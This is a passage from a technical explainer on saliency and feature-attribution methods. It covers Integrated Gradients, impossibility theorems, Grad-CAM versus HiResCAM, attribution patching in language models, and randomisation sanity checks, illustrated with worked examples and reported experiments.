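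Finite changes can also produce unrealistic inputs. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest part of an image whose removal would destroy a classifier's prediction. Without constraints, the search produced artefacts instead. It added structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph, and in a photograph of a pole it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole in place. They got more sensible results by blurring regions instead of blanking them and by requiring the removed regions to have simple outlines.

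### Integrated Gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed a method to deal with saturation. They had found that they could not tell from experiments whether a strange-looking map was caused by a fault in the model, a fault in the explanation method, or artefacts from altering the image. They therefore listed properties that any good method should have and looked for a method that had them.

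Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of features. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations along the line are enough.

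For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 until the sum reaches 1 at $\alpha=0.5$, and 0 after that. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the full change in output from 0 to 1. In the fireboat photograph, the same averaging includes the gradients at low brightness, where the boat and its spout of water had the largest effect.

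Sundararajan and colleagues state these requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it.
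- **Completeness.** The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that play the same role in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom whenever the output saturates. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid this by passing finite differences back through the network instead of derivatives. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so these methods can score the same input features differently in two networks that give the same output for every input.

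Integrated Gradients scores also stay the same when someone changes a feature's units and adjusts the model and baseline to match, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains as invariance to stretching and shifting. Raw gradients lack this property. For example, the derivative with respect to height in centimetres is a hundredth of the derivative with respect to height in metres.

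The axioms allow more methods than the original paper claimed. Other researchers found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proposes revised sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within certain classes of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves describe a rival method, Shapley-Shubik, which switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley-Shubik gives each feature half. They concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

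The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but they describe different comparisons. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output. But black pixels in the photograph then match the baseline and score zero, so the explanation again leaves out the black ball.

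Unlike the gradient, Integrated Gradients doesn't describe how the output changes near the input. Removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, even though the scores (0.5, 0.5) suggest that it would halve the output.

### The impossibility theorems

People routinely use such scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of cancer trials, researchers used SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. They concluded that eligibility criteria with scores near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such scores can't in general support conclusions like this.

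Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear in the following senses. The baseline is a probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs, which may be concentrated on a single input. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ always satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear.

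The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some weight outside this interval, as a black image or a varied training set normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

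The proof works by changing a model far from the input. For a model that depends on only one feature, a complete and linear method must give that feature the score $f(x_j)-\mathbb E f(X_j)$, which depends only on the output at the input and the average output over the baseline. We can therefore fix any behaviour near the input and adjust the function elsewhere until the score takes any value we choose.

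Suppose the input is $x=1$, the baseline is 0 and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.1. One model is $f(x)=x$. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, then follows $2-x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete and linear method gives the feature a score of 1 in both, even though increasing the feature within the interval raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Lowering the first model's output at the baseline to −4 would also change the feature's score from 1 to 5 without changing the model's outputs in the interval.

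A rule for deciding between "rises" and "falls" from the score must treat these two models alike. If the rule chooses "rises" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ about the first and $1-q$ about the second. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in the language of statistical tests. If specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among the models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest among those that fall, then

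$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

Flipping a coin also achieves a total of 1. The same bound holds for deciding whether the output depends on a feature at all.

The plain gradient does better on small enough changes. In the example, it is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small $\delta$, a test based on the gradient perfectly separates models whose output hardly responds to a feature from models whose output responds clearly. Complete and linear methods are still limited to the coin-flip bound for such changes, because their scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, even when the baseline is far away. Using them to fix saturation therefore means losing the only guarantee the gradient had.

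The bound concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated this for the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. When the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between one half and 1, any complete and linear score has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the models.

### Experiments on eight datasets

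The scores might work better on trained networks than the theorems guarantee. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five contained tabular data on wine, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and the other three (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) contained small images. Test accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the seven classification datasets.

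For each network, they took 20 test examples and changed one feature at a time, trying 20 values within 10% of the feature's range on either side of its original value. They measured whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature. They then tried to predict both results from each method's scores, using 40 thresholds.

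SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing, but only on some of the tables. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The gradient's failure on images shows how little its guarantee covers, since even a 10% change in one pixel was too large. The results were similar for neighbourhoods from 50% of the range down to 1%. Below that, the limits of computer arithmetic meant that the output didn't change at all. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that gradients did better on tables because those networks had learned simpler functions. The experiments tested single pixels, which seldom matter much by themselves, so they don't show how well the methods pick out larger regions of an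 image.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then query the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether a watermark affects a prediction. They can change the watermark at random many times and record the output. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

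$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and they never report an effect where none exists. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials detect the effect of a single feature 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries work best when the user already suspects a few features. They are much less practical for searching a whole photograph.

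### Replies to the theorems

Sarpong and Commey offer a way to defend Integrated Gradients after these results. They argue that every attribution method depends on choices, such as the baseline and the path, and that its scores have meaning only relative to those choices. So when two methods disagree, it is usually a mistake to ask which is correct. On this view, Integrated Gradients is still a valid way to divide up the difference between two outputs. Defending it this way means giving up the use that Bilodeau and colleagues attacked, because a feature's share of that difference doesn't predict how the output will respond to the next change in the feature. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report their choices along with their scores, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

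Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms. They consider a smooth model and any method that is linear, complete relative to a baseline $x'$, and gives a score of zero to features that never affect the output. They prove that its scores must have the form

$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x)\odot(x-x')+\phi(x,R),$$

where $R$ is the part of $f$ that a first-order Taylor expansion around $x$ leaves out. If the method responds smoothly to changes in the model, the last term is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. For a nearly linear model, all these methods therefore agree with the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They can differ substantially only when the model is strongly curved, and there the axioms give little reason to trust one over another.

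Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They choose the scores for a simple model that outputs 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, then build other models as sums of these. In the basic version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range over all their possible values. For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1), each feature gets a score of 1, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. This matches the intuition about sufficient evidence better than (0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). But an average output doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if the feature changed, so these scores don't help with the tasks in the theorems either.

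*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when some features are nearly copies of each other, no ranking of features can both stay the same across training runs and be faithful to every resulting model. This is because equally accurate models may rely on different copies. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems, in contrast, apply to a single fixed model.

### Faithfulness to a stated change

Some work from 2026 builds the advice to name a task into the definition of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, meaning changes that someone makes to the input or to the model's inner values, and a stated tolerance $\xi$. One condition, agreement, requires that the scores predict the effect of each intervention closely enough:

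$$\big|\,\Delta f_{\text{observed}}-\Delta f_{\text{predicted}}\,\big|\le \xi .$$

The other condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Agreement can be checked by hand for $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1), with Integrated Gradients computed from the baseline (0, 0).

| Intervention | Observed change | Gradient's prediction | Integrated Gradients' prediction |
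|---|---|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Set both to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Which method is better here depends on which removals the stated family includes. The gradient is perfectly faithful if the family includes only single removals, and Integrated Gradients is perfectly faithful if it includes only the joint removal. If the family includes all three removals, neither method meets a tolerance below 0.5, and both have an average error of one third.

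*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes two measures for such comparisons: the correlation between scores and measured effects, and the average absolute gap between them. Scores can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, scores that are always half the true effect correlate perfectly with it but get the size of every effect wrong.

The effects also have to be measured in the right system. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP scores for features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model's internal activity. The scores explain a small classifier that takes these features as input, but the test sets a feature to zero or adds to it and records the change in the language model's own behaviour. A control run passes the activity through the autoencoder unedited, so that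 the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the feature.

Validity is harder to achieve with an existing model. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words. Because the model was trained with masked words, masking a word is a fair way to remove it. Their paper promotes this design, but it makes sense to require training on masked inputs even without that design in mind. An ordinary image classifier was not trained on photographs with missing regions. If its output changes when someone blacks out a patch, the change may be due to the missing content or to the unfamiliar black patch.

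## Grad-CAM and gradients taken at an inner layer

Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to a late layer of an image network rather than single pixels. At that layer, a few hundred positions represent tens of thousands of pixels.

### Feature maps and class activation mapping

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter and usually applies a ReLU. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, which has large values wherever the filter's pattern, such as fur, occurs.

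Each layer has many filters and passes all their maps to the next layer. Later maps usually have fewer cells, and each cell depends on a larger part of the image. In VGG-16, a standard network of this kind, the last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes input from every cell, so a unit's position no longer corresponds to a place in the image.

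Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that a simpler ending makes the locations easy to recover. In their networks, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and a single fully connected layer computes the logits from these averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Without a bias, the logit is

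$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the class activation map (CAM). Their average is exactly the logit, so the map shows how much each cell contributed to it.

The drawback is that a network needs this ending. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of three well-known networks with average pooling and trained the networks further on 1.3 million photographs. They report that accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. The drop was larger for AlexNet, the oldest of the three, whose error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. They had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%.

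In return, the maps located objects well. Boxes drawn around the highlighted regions had an error rate of 42.9% on the ImageNet localisation test, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, who used a different network. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes reduced the 42.9% error rate to 37.1%.

### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained similar maps without changing or retraining the network. Where a network has no weight $w^c_k$ connecting a map directly to a class, they use the average gradient of the logit over the map's cells:

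$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

They then add up the maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Finally, they enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells and display it as a heat map.

In the architecture that class activation mapping requires, the derivative of the logit is $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell of map $k$. The average is therefore also $w^c_k/Z$, and Grad-CAM returns the class activation map divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor $1/Z$.

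The ReLU removes cells that count against the class, which often belong to another object in the picture. In one comparison, leaving out the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

A Grad-CAM map is coarser than a pixel gradient because in VGG-16 it starts from 196 cells instead of 50,176 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. It is smoother partly because interpolation blends neighbouring cells. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over each feature map, so any remaining detail comes from the feature maps themselves. Finally, the gradient picks up much less noise because it passes back through only the last few layers instead of all the way to the pixels.

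This coarseness can hide thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed the frames of bicycles. Taking the gradient at an earlier layer makes localisation worse, because filters there respond to local patterns such as edges. To restore detail, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient that passes back only positive values.

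### The original tests

For localisation, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Top-1 error counts only the network's first prediction of the class, while top-5 error allows five predictions.

| Method, with VGG-16 | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
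| Pixel gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| Class activation mapping (modified network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the pixel gradient and roughly matched class activation mapping, without the loss of accuracy. As with the earlier box-drawing tests, this result doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

Two studies with online workers used Guided Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 people looked at visualisations made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each visualisation was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone, over 90 pairs of image and category with nine ratings each. Random guessing would be right half the time, so even the better result was only about 11 percentage points above chance.

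In the second study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2 after seeing a visualisation from each. VGG-16 scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could therefore identify the better network from the explanations, but Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of this effect.

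Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and each method's map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation mapping and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest, but it is still weak and leaves most of the variation in the effects of covering patches unexplained.

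Grad-CAM was more useful for diagnosing a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training images came from a search engine, and the network reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps did point to a real fault in the data, but the improvement doesn't prove them right, because balancing the data might have helped whatever they had shown.

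Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial changes, but it also means that a convincing map for a class can appear when the network gives that class almost no probability, so the map alone doesn't explain the prediction.

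### When averaging reverses the evidence

Averaging the gradient can make Grad-CAM highlight a cell that counts against the class. Suppose a network has a single feature map $A$, with these values and gradients:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradient is $(-1+1+1+3)/4=1$. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 1, so the top-left cell, with a value of 4, is the brightest. If we multiply each value by its own gradient instead, we get

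$$\begin{pmatrix}-4&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the top-left cell counts against the class, and the bottom-right cell is the strongest evidence for it. If the logit is a linear function of the map without a bias, it equals the sum of these products, which is 1. Setting the top-left cell, which is the brightest in Grad-CAM, to zero would raise the logit from 1 to 5.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying cell by cell for this reason. Their method, HiResCAM, computes

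$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k ,$$

which is gradient times input with the feature maps as the input. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the products are the very terms that the network adds up to get the logit. Whether this guarantee holds, and whether the two methods agree, depends on how the network ends.

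| Layers after the last feature maps | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree? | Do HiResCAM's values add up to the logit, apart from the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | Yes, after rescaling | Yes |
| One fully connected layer | Not in general | Yes |
| Several fully connected layers | Not in general | Not in general |

Many widely used networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, are in the first row, so the objection doesn't affect Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, which is in the third row, or when applied at an earlier layer.

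To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. They measured the distance between each explanation and the terms of the logit on a standard set of photographs. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network.

They then showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map larger 14% of the time. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects in both networks. The less faithful explanation therefore seemed more plausible, which is the danger that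 Jacovi and Goldberg described.

The errors can matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM suggested that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer, but enlarging the heat map can make it seem to apply to the pixels underneath as well. Each cell depends on a much larger region of the photograph than the block it covers in the heat map, so a cell over a horse's head may be bright partly because of something beside the horse.

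### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Many newer vision models are transformers, which don't have convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers and updates these lists over many layers. We can take the same entry from every list, arrange these numbers in a grid by patch position, and use the grid as a feature map in Grad-CAM's formula.

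Many vision transformers take their answer from an extra list that doesn't belong to any patch. At the final layer, the patches' lists no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. The transformer also mixes information between patches at every layer, so the list for a patch of sky may by then describe the bird next to it. A bright cell is therefore less certain to refer to the part of the image beneath it than in a convolutional network.

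Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, prefer to search for image regions by masking. They argue that in models that answer questions about pictures, gradients through the image encoder are unreliable guides to cause and effect, because an answer depends on how the image and the text interact. Their experiments include CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the methods they compare include Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for CLIP.

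Masking measures finite changes directly but takes far more computation than a gradient. A greedy search that ranks 64 regions by adding the best remaining one each time needs 2,080 runs of the model. Gu and colleagues reduce the computation by searching for a small set of regions instead of a full ranking. They score explanations by inserting and deleting regions, which favours methods that search by masking, for the reason Han and colleagues gave.

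### Six networks that judge authenticity

Convolutional networks remain common in research that uses models to study human perception. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) asked whether explanations of such models can reveal what makes people see an image as authentic. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated this ten times per network with different random starting weights and data splits.

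The best networks' predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.63, while disagreement among the raters limited any model to about 0.82. The researchers then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method that covers squares of three sizes at every pixel and records the change in the predicted rating.

Grad-CAM maps from the ten repetitions had an average correlation with one another of 0.99 for four of the six networks, and of 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. Some of this stability is to be expected, because the frozen networks produced the same feature maps every time and only the weights on those maps could change.

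Maps from different networks agreed much less. Correlations between Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate, and those between masking maps were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. LIME's explanations also agreed little, although its linear models reproduced the networks' behaviour only moderately well.

The VGG networks turned out to be predicting image quality instead of authenticity. People tend to rate sharp, well-made images as authentic, and once the researchers removed the effect of image quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. A heat map alone would not have revealed this, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the prediction but not which property of those parts mattered.

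Smooth, coarse maps correlate more easily than detailed ones, so the higher agreement between Grad-CAM maps does not show that Grad-CAM is more faithful than masking. Disagreement between networks does not show that the maps are wrong either, because the networks may really use different parts of an image. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not test faithfulness themselves, and relied on earlier work in which Grad-CAM had passed checks with randomised weights. Their result does limit what can be inferred about people, because if several models predict people's ratings about equally well and point to different regions, none of their maps is good evidence of what people look at.

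### Attribution patching in language models

In language models, researchers use gradients at inner layers to find which components produce a behaviour. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". If we replace the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation (its output) with its activation on the second prompt. The resulting change in the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shows how much this component matters for telling the two prompts apart.

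Each component needs its own run, which gets expensive in a model with tens of thousands of components per layer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects with a gradient. If $M$ is the gap between the logits, $a$ the component's activation and $\delta$ the change to its value on the other prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta .$$

Computing the estimates for all components takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used this approach to find circuits, the parts of a model responsible for particular tasks. They report that it beat all existing automated methods.

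If we replace an activation $a$ with zero, $\delta$ is $-a$, and the formula gives HiResCAM's product with the sign reversed. Attribution patching uses a value from a real prompt instead of zero, so the new activation is one the component can produce. But the rest of the model is still processing the other prompt, and the combination may never occur in normal use.

The estimate fails when the output doesn't change in a straight line between the two activations. *AtP* (2024) describes two cases in which the estimate misses components that matter. The first occurs in a transformer's attention, where a softmax sets how much information each word takes from the others. When the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word, its gradient is close to zero, even though fully replacing the activation could shift the attention to a different word. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients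 only for the later steps corrects this. In the second case, a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so small errors in the gradient can hide the true total. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass makes such components easier to find.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a general warning sign from the next term of the Taylor expansion. The error is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{T}H\delta$, where $H$ is here the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. They divide its size by the size of the estimate:

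$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{T}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The function $M(a)=a-\tfrac12a^2$ has slope 1 and second derivative −1 at $a=0$. If $a=0$ is replaced with $a=1$, the estimate is 1, the true effect is 0.5 and $\tilde R$ is 0.5. If it is replaced with $a=2$, the estimate is 2, the true effect is zero and $\tilde R$ is 1. A score near 1 therefore means the error may be as large as the estimate.

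The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature from these layers was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. Adding the full second-order term takes one extra backward pass. For large replacements, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

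This correction assumes that the output curves smoothly. In a ReLU network the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so for $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ at $a=0.5$, a single correction would miss the jump in slope at $a=1$. Many language models use smoother activation functions, which suit the method better.

Running a few exact replacements also helps. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in a test on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the error. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. They therefore measured a sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The shift helps only if the unmeasured errors mostly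 have the same sign, since otherwise it corrects some estimates and worsens others.

Even exact patching can miss a component when another does the same job, just as removing one feature at a time misses two features that are each sufficient. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore caution that accurate estimates for single components don't show that a circuit made from them is faithful. To test the circuit, researchers have to replace several components together.

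## Whether a saliency map depends on what the model learned

A saliency map that explains a model should change when the model has learned something different, and it should stay the same for two models that make the same predictions on every input. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture, fails the first requirement because it doesn't use a model. Its output can still look like a good saliency map, since people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

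### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first condition in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They worked layer by layer from the logits down towards the pixels until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. The largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. The others were small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

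In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps match those of a normally trained network, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and getting the same explanations as before.

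"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured similarity mainly by rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, using both signed scores and absolute values. On ImageNet it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges in each map.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
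|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights plausible parts of the object |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that input gradients and Grad-CAM pass their sanity checks, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which uses it, fail. This weakens the two user studies by Selvaraju and colleagues, because both relied on the methods that failed. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. Its maps for Inception v3, compared by SSIM, stayed about as similar to the originals after the model's weights were randomized as those of Guided Backpropagation did.

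On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation of absolute values remained high. For Gradient × Input, this mixed result comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. For example, four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and gradients (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6) give the products (0, 0, 0.5, −0.6). If randomising the weights changes the gradients to (−0.7, 0.2, −0.4, 0.7), the products become (0, 0, −0.4, 0.7). Both signs have flipped, but the first two pixels are still zero and the last two still stand out, so the two maps have the same shape in absolute value.

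Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one random 3 by 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map.

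### How a backward pass can ignore later layers

Guided Backpropagation follows the ordinary backward pass but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. We can see the effect in the earlier two-unit network,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad f=2h_1+3h_2 .$$

At (1, 0.2) both units are on and the gradient is (5, −4). Guided Backpropagation gives the same result, because the values passed back to the units, 2 and 3, are both positive. If the last layer instead computes $2h_1-3h_2$, the gradient becomes (−1, 8), but Guided Backpropagation discards the −3 and returns (2, 2). If the weight on $h_2$ is −30, the gradient is (−28, 62), and Guided Backpropagation still returns (2, 2), omitting the second unit even though it now dominates the output.

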